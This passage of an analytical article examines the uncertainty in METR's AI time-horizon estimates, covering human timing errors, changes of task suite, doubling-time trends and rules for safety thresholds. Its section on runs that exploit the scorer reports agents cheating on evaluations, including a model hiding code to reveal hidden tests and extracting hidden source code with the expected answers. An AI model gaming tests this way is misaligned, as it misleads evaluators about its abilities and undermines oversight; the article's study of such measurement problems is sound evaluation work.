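Errors that grow with task length are more of a problem, because they affect strong models more than weak ones. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the time labels on hard tasks would be too short relative to those on easy tasks, and the newest models' horizons would be too short as well. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler asks METR for. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats the human times as known because its author also lacked some of the raw data, and it warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

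### Runs that exploit the scorer

The agent's results contain errors too. A program scores every run, and it can check only what it was programmed to check. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

A more recent problem is that some agents pass tasks without doing them. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. The standard method counts cheating runs as failures.

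For most of the chart's history, this was a minor clean-up step, but in June 2026 it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught that model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

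The toy suite shows why the treatment of runs with cheating matters so much. A hypothetical model passes 90% of its one-hour runs. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it cheats in four, passes three of the others and fails three. The last column of the table gives METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Toy pass rate at 16 hours | Toy horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol |
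|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 7.4 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 3 of 6 | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as passes | 7 of 10 | 91 hours | more than 270 hours |

The same runs give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on the scoring rule. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Changing the curve or capping the labels left Opus 4.6 inside its published interval, but both alternative figures for GPT-5.6 Sol lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. The bootstrap can't capture this difference because every redraw uses the same scoring rule.

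Excluding the runs in which the model cheated would be fair only if it cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. A model has more to gain from cheating when a task is hard to solve honestly, so excluding those runs probably removes more would-be failures than would-be passes. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

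Counting cheating runs as failures is a reasonable way to measure how often the model completes tasks as instructed, but a less reliable way to measure what it can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A developer that trained its next model to cheat less could raise the measured horizon even if the model had learned nothing new about programming. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so changing the wording could also change a horizon.

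Mistakes in detecting cheating also affect the horizon. In the toy suite, if METR missed one of the four cheating runs, the pass rate at 16 hours would be 4 of 10 and the horizon would rise from 7.4 to 10.4 hours. Wrongly flagging a successful run as cheating would lower the horizon. These errors affect models differently depending on how often they cheat, so they don't cancel out when two models are compared on the same suite.

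METR did not regard any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions in response to the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

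## Estimates before and after the tasks were changed

The bootstrap imitates a change of suite by resampling the tasks METR already has. METR has also replaced the suite itself, in January 2026 and again in November, and in March it recomputed the horizons without the publicly visible tasks. In January and March it estimated horizons for the same models on both versions, which gives a direct check on whether the published intervals were wide enough.

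### What METR changed in January 2026

METR changed TH1.0 into TH1.1 by removing 15 tasks, adding 73 and revising 53 of the 155 it kept. All the new tasks come from HCAST, were not in the original paper and have since passed METR's quality checks. Most of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or a loophole that let an agent score without doing the work. Of the 53 revisions, 27 changed only the task's definition, 13 changed only its human time and 13 changed both, so about one in six of the 155 tasks got a new human time.

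METR carried 102 tasks over to TH1.1 unchanged. If these include the 66 very short SWAA tasks, only the other 36 take people a minute or more. Strong models pass nearly every SWAA task, so for them TH1.1 is close to a new suite.

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog review of the 2025 paper, mentions a likely reason. METR counted attempts as failures if people hadn't finished after eight hours, so nobody could record a time longer than that. The five measured tasks in TH1.1 are probably its five RE-Bench problems, which have a fixed time of eight hours, and the other 26 long tasks probably all have estimated lengths. The counts don't match exactly for TH1.0, which had seven RE-Bench problems and six measured long tasks.

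### How far the horizons moved

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models with TH1.0 horizons. It skipped models that companies had withdrawn, models far behind the leaders, and very old ones such as GPT-2 that would have needed a different scaffold. The announcement gives old and new figures for seven models. These figures predate METR's March correction to its fitting code.

| Model | TH1.0 horizon in minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Change | Change in old standard errors |
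|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% | +0.2 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% | +1.2 |
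| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% | +0.2 |

The last column is the change in ln h divided by the standard error implied by the old interval. That standard error is the interval's width on the logarithmic scale divided by 3.92.

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval started at 4.0 minutes and whose new estimate is 3.6 minutes. The root-mean-square change across the seven models is about 1.2 standard errors. Estimates from two unrelated suites would typically differ by 1.4 standard errors, because each has its own error, and estimates from suites that share tasks should differ by less. The intervals were therefore about the right width. This is weak evidence, though, because all seven models attempted the same tasks, so one unusual batch of new tasks affects all of their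 estimates.

The estimated horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell on the new suite, TH1.1, while those of every later model rose. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that the quantity being estimated has changed slightly. An interval around one model's horizon can't show this pattern, which makes the overall trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 is shorter on the new suite.

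GPT-4's 57% drop may also have a simpler cause, a small change in its pass rate. Both estimates lie on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, where a few more failures move the estimated horizon a long way.

Comparisons between models also changed. On TH1.0, the later GPT-4 had a 57% longer horizon than the earlier one, but on TH1.1 the two are level. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. A change of suite can remove a gap between two versions of one company's model, even though models share many of their errors.

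Adding long tasks greatly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. Its upper end was 11.5 times the lower end on TH1.0 and 4.3 times on TH1.1. The ratio stayed at about 4.1 for GPT-5 and grew slightly for the two GPT-4 versions. Opus 4.5 was the model closest to the old suite's ceiling, so its estimate could improve the most from tasks it might fail. Some of the narrowing is illusory, because the bootstrap treats each human time as exact, although nobody measured those times for most of the new long tasks.

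Using a task suite from another source can change horizon estimates much more. In early 2026, horizons that outsiders computed from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's.

### New software for the same tasks

METR also changed the software that runs the tests. It had used Vivaria, a system it built itself in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate this change from the change of tasks, it ran three models on both suites with both systems:

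| Horizon in minutes | TH1.0 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, Inspect and METR's earlier evaluation system give nearly the same horizons. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell by 35% and o3's by 17% when METR switched to Inspect. The new tasks therefore lengthened o3's horizon by 23% or 53%, depending on which system METR used for the comparison.

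The bootstrap intervals don't help judge these differences, because they account for variation in which tasks are sampled, and both systems ran the same tasks. METR instead compared each model's success rate on each task under the two systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR found a significant difference on only three individual tasks, about as many as chance would produce among the 82 tasks where the success rates differed.

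METR concludes that the new software explains a relatively small share of the changes in horizons, which fits the figures for the new suite. But when METR ran two stronger models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Sonnet 4.5's 34% rise on identical tasks is larger than four of the seven changes in the first table. METR did not find Sonnet 4.5's success rates significantly different between the old and new software, so most of that rise is probably due to chance variation between runs.

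### Leaving out the public tasks

The 34 public tasks that METR left out in March are one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and the five RE-Bench problems. The listings include a request that developers not train on them, but the tasks may still have appeared in a model's training data.

On the 194 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7, while most other models' barely moved. To find out why, METR looked at the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, did not pass on every run:

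| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which does worse" (local research) | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Train a small language model to chat, using reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small training runs | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
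| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 passed the fifth RE-Bench problem every time, which brought its average over the five to 40%. Its fitted curve predicts about 42% for eight-hour tasks, so its RE-Bench results were typical for tasks of that length. Opus 4.6's curve predicts 56%, but the model averaged 97% on the four RE-Bench problems in the table, so leaving them out lowers its curve.

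The weights magnify the effect. Judging by METR's task names, each RE-Bench problem seems to be its own family, so each would count fully. If METR treated the five as one family, together they would count as 2.2 tasks instead of five. Treating them as separate families also affects the interval, because only about 0.6% of bootstrap redraws leave out all five, even though a suite without this kind of work would have been just as reasonable.

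*How to game the METR plot*, written when METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, had already argued that a model could lengthen its estimated horizon by solving the long RE-Bench tasks through luck or overfitting. METR thinks Opus 4.6's RE-Bench results appear legitimate, and points to Anthropic's own tests, where the model did especially well on other research tasks that consist of improving a score.

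Anthropic's statement that it did not train Opus 4.6 on the public tasks covers only those exact tasks. A company could truthfully say the same after training a model on many similar problems, which would raise its RE-Bench scores more than its general skill at long tasks. The model's ability on such problems would still be real, but the 12-hour figure would describe a narrower kind of work than readers assume.

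The private suite is also biased. It contains no RE-Bench problems, so it has little open-ended machine-learning research, and it has probably lost every long task with a measured human time. Neither 12 hours nor 7 hours is correct. The choice of suite matters most for the comparison with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months earlier, according to Cotra. If Opus 4.5's time horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes on both suites, as estimated in January, Opus 4.6's is 2.2 times as long on all tasks and 1.3 times as long on the private ones. The old seven-month doubling time would give a factor of 1.3 over that period.

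The 80% horizons changed more. Most recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon fell from about 70 minutes to about 50. Models may have seen the public tasks, or METR may have published easier ones, since Opus 4.5 passed 28 of the 34 on every run. To separate the two explanations, METR would need private tasks that closely match the public ones in subject, length and difficulty.

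### Longer tasks in TH2

Newsroom America reports that TH2, which METR published on 20 November 2026, has more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues present the new evidence as a guide to how much public models could speed up AI research. The report's appendices cover how METR timed people and estimated difficulty, diagnostics for the horizons, and the modelling of another measure, abbreviated MCI.

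The only time horizon the press has reported for a named model is roughly a working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, a figure Faisal takes from The Information. That is longer than any task in TH1.1, a suite on which METR had called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The ceiling has therefore risen, and METR can again estimate time horizons for the leading models.

The ceiling remains, though, because a good estimate also needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Under the logistic formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 has a 10% chance of success on tasks of about 500 hours, or three months of work. With Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, the figure is about 1,600 hours. Unless TH2 contains many independent tasks of several hundred hours, the estimate for a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra again depends partly on the shape of the curve. Faisal's article reports that horizons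 still double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the leading models would reach 160 hours about seven months after reaching 40.

The press coverage also doesn't show how much of the week-long horizon comes from the model and how much from the new tasks. In January, METR made this clear for TH1.1 by publishing the old and new figures side by side. If TH2 lengthened horizons by the same proportion as TH1.1 lengthened GPT-5's, a 40-hour result would correspond to about 26 hours on the older tasks. The change of tasks is larger this time, so the shift could be larger too. A week-long horizon on TH2 also depends heavily on estimates of how long tasks take humans. If these are as noisy as METR's earlier estimates, a task labeled 160 hours could easily take 40 hours or 640.

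METR also gave models work that requires judgment and is not scored automatically. Models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. They also designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, and that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar.

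No model is near a ceiling on these exercises, but a handful of grades gives a much coarser measure than a horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. The employees' tasks were both harder to do and harder to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from judgment.

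### What it costs to time people on long tasks

The eight-hour limit on human attempts made sense for the first suite, whose tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). With longer tasks, the same limit would make the recorded human times too short. Suppose the median person needs eight hours for a task and people vary as much as METR found in March, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural log of completion time. Half of them would run out of time, and the other half would average 4.3 hours, which METR would record as the task's length. For a 16-hour task, about one person in five would finish, in 5.2 hours on average.

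METR therefore has to pay people for as long as the work takes, and the hours add up quickly. The table uses METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour and assumes four successful attempts per task. Thirty independent tasks near a model's horizon would give an interval of a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 in each direction, depending on the slope.

| Human time per task | Paid hours per task | Paid hours for 30 tasks | Cost for 30 tasks |
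|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 32 | 960 | $48,000 |
| 40 hours | 160 | 4,800 | $240,000 |
| 160 hours | 640 | 19,200 | $960,000 |
| 500 hours | 2,000 | 60,000 | $3 million |

Timing all the tasks in METR's first suite took 2,529 hours, about the same as for four tasks in the 160-hour row. These figures are minimums because they leave out failed attempts, bonuses and the cost of writing the tasks.

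Timing more tasks once each would be a better use of the money than timing each task four times. With a slope of 0.87, the formulas for the draw of tasks and for errors in the human times imply that timing the same tasks once instead of four times widens the interval by only about 4%. For the same number of paid hours, METR could time 120 tasks once each and cut the interval from a factor of 2.3 each way to about 1.5. But it would have to write four times as many tasks, a single failed attempt would leave a task without a time, and the noisier times would inflate the strongest models' horizons.

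The same arithmetic helps explain why METR relies on cheaper substitutes such as experts' estimates. Using estimates for every task would make the interval only about 8% wider than using four timings per task, as long as the errors are random. But experts may consistently overestimate or underestimate how long weeks-long tasks take, and adding more tasks won't correct that.

METR could check for such a bias by timing a sample of tasks. Timing 20 tasks of 160 hours once each would measure the average error of the estimates to within a factor of about 1.8. It would take 3,200 hours of work and cost at least $160,000, far less than timing every long task, and the result would apply to every model on the chart.

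Finding people to time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A human time is useful only if the person worked without AI, and METR has found that programmers are increasingly reluctant to do that. In its follow-up trial of how much AI speeds up experienced developers, some declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, and METR now considers the trial's design unreliable. Developers who won't work without AI for an afternoon are unlikely to do so for a month, and those who do agree may be slower or less experienced than the professionals METR wants to measure.

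METR doesn't need human times when its own researchers grade the work, as in the evaluation-design exercise. But it has to measure a human time only once and can then use it for every later model, whereas its researchers have to grade each new model's work.

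## Growth rates drawn from uncertain estimates

METR knows how fast horizons are growing much more precisely than it knows Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, which could have been eight hours or 12. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For its January 2026 estimates, METR had 17 leading models on TH1.0 and 11 on TH1.1.

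### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Suppose four models come out six months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. The table shows what happens under two kinds of error in METR's human times.

| Release | True horizon | Every human time is twice too long | Human times are too long by more on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 30 min | 1 h | 30 min |
| Month 6 | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h 9 min |
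| Month 12 | 2 h | 4 h | 2 h 38 min |
| Month 18 | 4 h | 8 h | 6 h 4 min |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |

In the third column, every horizon is twice its true value, but the doubling time is correct because the error moves the whole line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. In the last column, each doubling of a task's true length inflates its recorded time by a further 15%. The first model's horizon is correct and the last model's is only 52% too long, but the estimated growth rate is too high.

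Errors that differ randomly between models also affect the slope, but they average out as models accumulate. If each ln h has a standard error s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation r, then

standard error of the slope = s × √(1 − r) / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean)

The shared part of the error cancels out, so a higher r reduces the result. If the intervals extend a factor of two each way, s is 0.35. With that s and the correlation of 0.38 that Kwa and colleagues found between models' surprises, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.4 to 9.3 months for four models. For 12 models at the same spacing, it runs from 5.6 to 6.4 months, although METR's estimate of each horizon is no more precise.

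METR's January note similarly argues that errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend. The suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the time estimates for the longest tasks were twice too long relative to those for the shortest, the true range would be 12 doublings, and the estimated doubling time would be only 8% too short.

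That defence is much weaker for a short period. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. If the estimated times for the long tasks were double the true times and Opus 4.5's horizon were really 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, which is the long-run pace.

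Some known errors do change the slope of the trend. The penalty on steep curves that METR corrected in March had shortened weak models' horizons and lengthened strong models' horizons, so the doubling times published in January were slightly too short. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 138. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would grow with task length.

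### The published doubling times

Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives METR's January 2026 figures, then the figure Faisal reports from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
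| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | none given | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | none given | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | about 110 days (3.6 months) | none given | 10 times |

On TH1.1, the uncertainty intervals for the long-run and post-2023 figures don't overlap, but they are only one day apart, at 161 and 162 days. On TH1.0, the post-2023 figure of 165 days lies inside the long-run interval, so that suite alone doesn't establish a speed-up from 2023.

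The evidence for a speed-up from 2024 is better. The growth rate is less certain than for the period since 2023, because the period is shorter and includes fewer models. If the uncertainty is 50% larger, the 109-day doubling time on TH1.0 would have an interval of roughly 90 to 145 days, which is still below the long-run interval. However, people chose 2024 as the start date after seeing the chart bend there, which weakens the evidence. A blog post on the January update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, but gets four months from the models of 2024 and 2025 and three from those of 2025 alone.

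The two suites give doubling times of 165 and 131 days for the period since 2023, with widely overlapping intervals. METR warns against being too reassured by the overlap, because its intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which would steepen the fitted trend.

November's doubling time of 110 days lies between the TH1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it doesn't show that growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) calculated 129 days since 2023 from METR's public data in *The Customer Is the Builder*, an economic study of coding agents, almost the same as in January. Fitting other curves doesn't change the estimates much either. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent reanalysis of 18 leading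 models, found that 80% horizons doubled every 111 to 121 days, and that a measure based on the whole success curve doubled about every 130 days.

The remaining uncertainty matters for forecasts. If leading models reached a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would take them to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in the summer of 2027. With a doubling time of 196 days, they would get there around the end of 2027. METR's original extrapolation put that milestone in 2030.

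The 80% horizons are a reason to doubt the steepest recent growth estimates. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon seemed to jump. A shallower success curve widens the gap between the two horizons. With the slopes Zhao fitted, 0.9 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months between those two models and the 80% horizon about every five. If slips on easy tasks explain part of the shallow slope, part of the growth in the 50% horizon isn't real.

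### Several shapes of growth fit the same points

A doubling time assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues compared trends for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend over time because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

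In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested four trajectory shapes on the TH1.1 results. Moss used item response theory with a random difficulty for each task, and made each model's ability a function of its release date. Moss estimated everything together, whereas METR fits horizons first and then a trend line. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from assumed ranges for the unknown quantities and narrows them with the data.

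With ability rising in a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This matches METR's 131 days. But an accelerating quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve fitted about equally well, and their forecasts differ by years:

| Growth in ability | Average date of a one-month 50% horizon (95% interval) | Average date of a 125-year 50% horizon (95% interval) |
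|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data barely changed the assumed range for that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

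A few years of results can't settle the shape of the growth curve. Suppose that one line of models doubles its horizon every four months, while another takes four months for its first doubling and 10% less time for each one after that. After three doublings the second line is about five weeks ahead, a gap smaller than the interval around any single model's estimate. After 12 doublings it is 19 months ahead, and it reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months. According to METR's January note, changing a parameter of this kind in the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, can move the forecast arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

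Data from older models helps a little. Thomas Kwa commented that METR has data back to GPT-2, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range well. When Moss refitted the curves with the older models included, the curves' scores were even closer together, but no single smooth trend fit the bend around 2024 well.

### What "an order of magnitude off" refers to

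The full title of the post adds that METR's 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". The claim depends on what an 80% horizon means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss distinguishes a "typical" definition, which uses a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" one, which uses a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing a two-hour task of average difficulty, a 98% chance on an easy one and a 27% chance on a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, the model passes 68% of two-hour tasks. Easy tasks can raise an 80% success rate by at most 20 points, but hard tasks can lower it by much more. The marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the typical one. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

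METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, and argued that METR reported something close to the typical horizon when users need the marginal one.

Kwa and Alexander Barry replied that this misreads METR's method. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, including hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but wasn't convinced that it is the marginal one either. Barry's Bayesian analysis, which uses the marginal definition, produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

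Barry guesses that the disagreement arises because Moss counted noise in the experts' time estimates as real variation in difficulty, which makes hard tasks look more common than they are. Barry treated tasks with measured times separately from those with estimated times. His explanation is plausible, given how noisy the estimates are, and it weakens the claim that METR's figures are ten times too long. It doesn't show that METR's figures are right, since careful analyses of much the same data still disagree by more than a factor of ten.

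The dispute has less effect on growth rates. In Moss's forecasts, the 80% horizon reaches one month or 125 years 10 to 20 months later under the marginal definition than under the typical one. Like the shared error in the four-model example, switching definitions moves the line down without changing its slope.

### Leaving out models above 16 hours

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, so anyone who follows that notice has to leave models above that mark out of the trend. This makes sense because the newest points have the widest intervals and the most influence on the slope. In the four-model example, doubling the estimate for the last model shortens the doubling time from 6 months to 4.6, while doubling the estimate for the third shortens it only to 5.5.

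Excluding models whose estimated horizons exceed a cut-off biases the trend. Suppose the cut-off is 16 hours and several new models all have true horizons of 16 hours, measured with intervals of a factor of three each way. About half the estimates will come out above 16 hours and be excluded. The rest will average about ten hours, so the newest part of the fitted trend line will be too low and growth will seem to slow when it hasn't.

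Cutting by date avoids this. An analyst would drop the first model above 16 hours and every model released after it, whatever their estimates. On TH1.1, the data for the fit would then end in spring 2026, and any later part of the line would be extrapolation. Another option is to keep the excluded models as lower bounds, which penalizes a line for passing far below them but not for passing above them by any amount. These points could reveal a speed-up but not a slowdown.

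Measurements on TH2 fill the gap, but they can't simply be added to the old trend line. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1 in late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours on TH2 roughly a year later, which suggests a doubling every four months. If TH2 gives horizons 1.5 times as long for the same model, the doubling time is about five months. Estimating a reliable trend across the two suites requires measuring several models on both.

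### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects to the more basic assumption that an extra hour of time horizon, or an extra doubling, is the same amount of improvement everywhere on METR's axis. Nothing guarantees this, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

Lewis tests the idea on METR's own figures. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes after the March correction, and Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd. He argues that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in horizons. The share of METR's tasks that models pass is consistent with this, since each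 additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

Lewis also doubts the acceleration in 2024, which came at about the time models had mastered the very short SWAA tasks and moved on to HCAST. If HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up at that point. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. This seems to be independent support, but Epoch cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Lewis suspects that new reasoning tests, which arrived along with models trained to reason, distorted several measures at once.

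Part of the objection does not apply on a logarithmic axis, where the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Whatever a doubling of the horizon implies about intelligence, it means the model now passes half of tasks that take people twice as long as before. Someone who wants to know when models will manage month-long software tasks can use the trend without deciding what capability is.

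Equal distances on the logarithmic axis don't always match equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so some of the fast growth in the two years after GPT-4 may come from models crossing that range. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Above 30 minutes the mismatch is small, so for the growth since early 2025, equal ratios of task length are a reasonable guide to equal steps in difficulty on METR's tasks.

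Growth rates in time horizons are a poor guide to growth in usefulness. As METR's January note points out, doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that companies can automate. Even if people have to step in half as often, each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

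## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A safety rule applies to individual models rather than to the growth trend across a series of them. Suppose a developer has promised extra tests or stricter security for any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, a working week. The evaluator has only an estimate of the model's horizon and a 95% interval. They could miss a crossing, leaving the safeguards off when the true horizon is above 40 hours, or raise a false alarm, applying the safeguards when it is below.

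### Three rules for one interval

The evaluator can compare the threshold with the estimate, the lower end of its interval or the upper end. Under a lower-limit rule, safeguards apply only when the whole interval lies above the threshold, so applying them requires showing that the model has crossed it. Under an upper-limit rule, safeguards apply unless the whole interval lies below the threshold, so avoiding them requires showing that the model hasn't crossed it.

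The table gives the chance that each rule triggers when the intervals extend a factor of two in each direction, as METR's typically did until late 2025.

| True horizon | Point-estimate rule | Lower-limit rule | Upper-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the threshold | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Half the threshold | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| Equal to the threshold | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
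| Twice the threshold | 97.5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Four times the threshold | over 99.9% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

Using the upper or lower limit instead of the point estimate shifts the trigger by one doubling. If horizons double about every four months, a rule based on the upper limit will typically trigger four months before one based on the point estimate, and a rule based on the lower limit four months after.

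The lower-limit rule favours the developer, especially when the measurement is imprecise. If the interval extends a factor of four each way, a model needs four times the threshold horizon to have an even chance of triggering the safeguards, so a developer could delay them by testing on few long tasks. The upper-limit rule favours the people exposed to the risk. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for a better suite, because a narrower interval delays the trigger. The point-estimate rule ignores the interval's width and favours neither side on average.

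The right rule depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed crossing does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, triggering has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that the model has crossed exceeds F/(F + M). The point-estimate rule suits someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. The upper-limit rule triggers at a probability of about 2.5%, which makes sense if a missed crossing is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm. The lower-limit rule makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as harmful as a missed crossing. The ratio of 39 comes from the convention of publishing 95% intervals, not from an assessment of the risk.

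### Claude Opus 4.6 at 8 hours and at 40 hours

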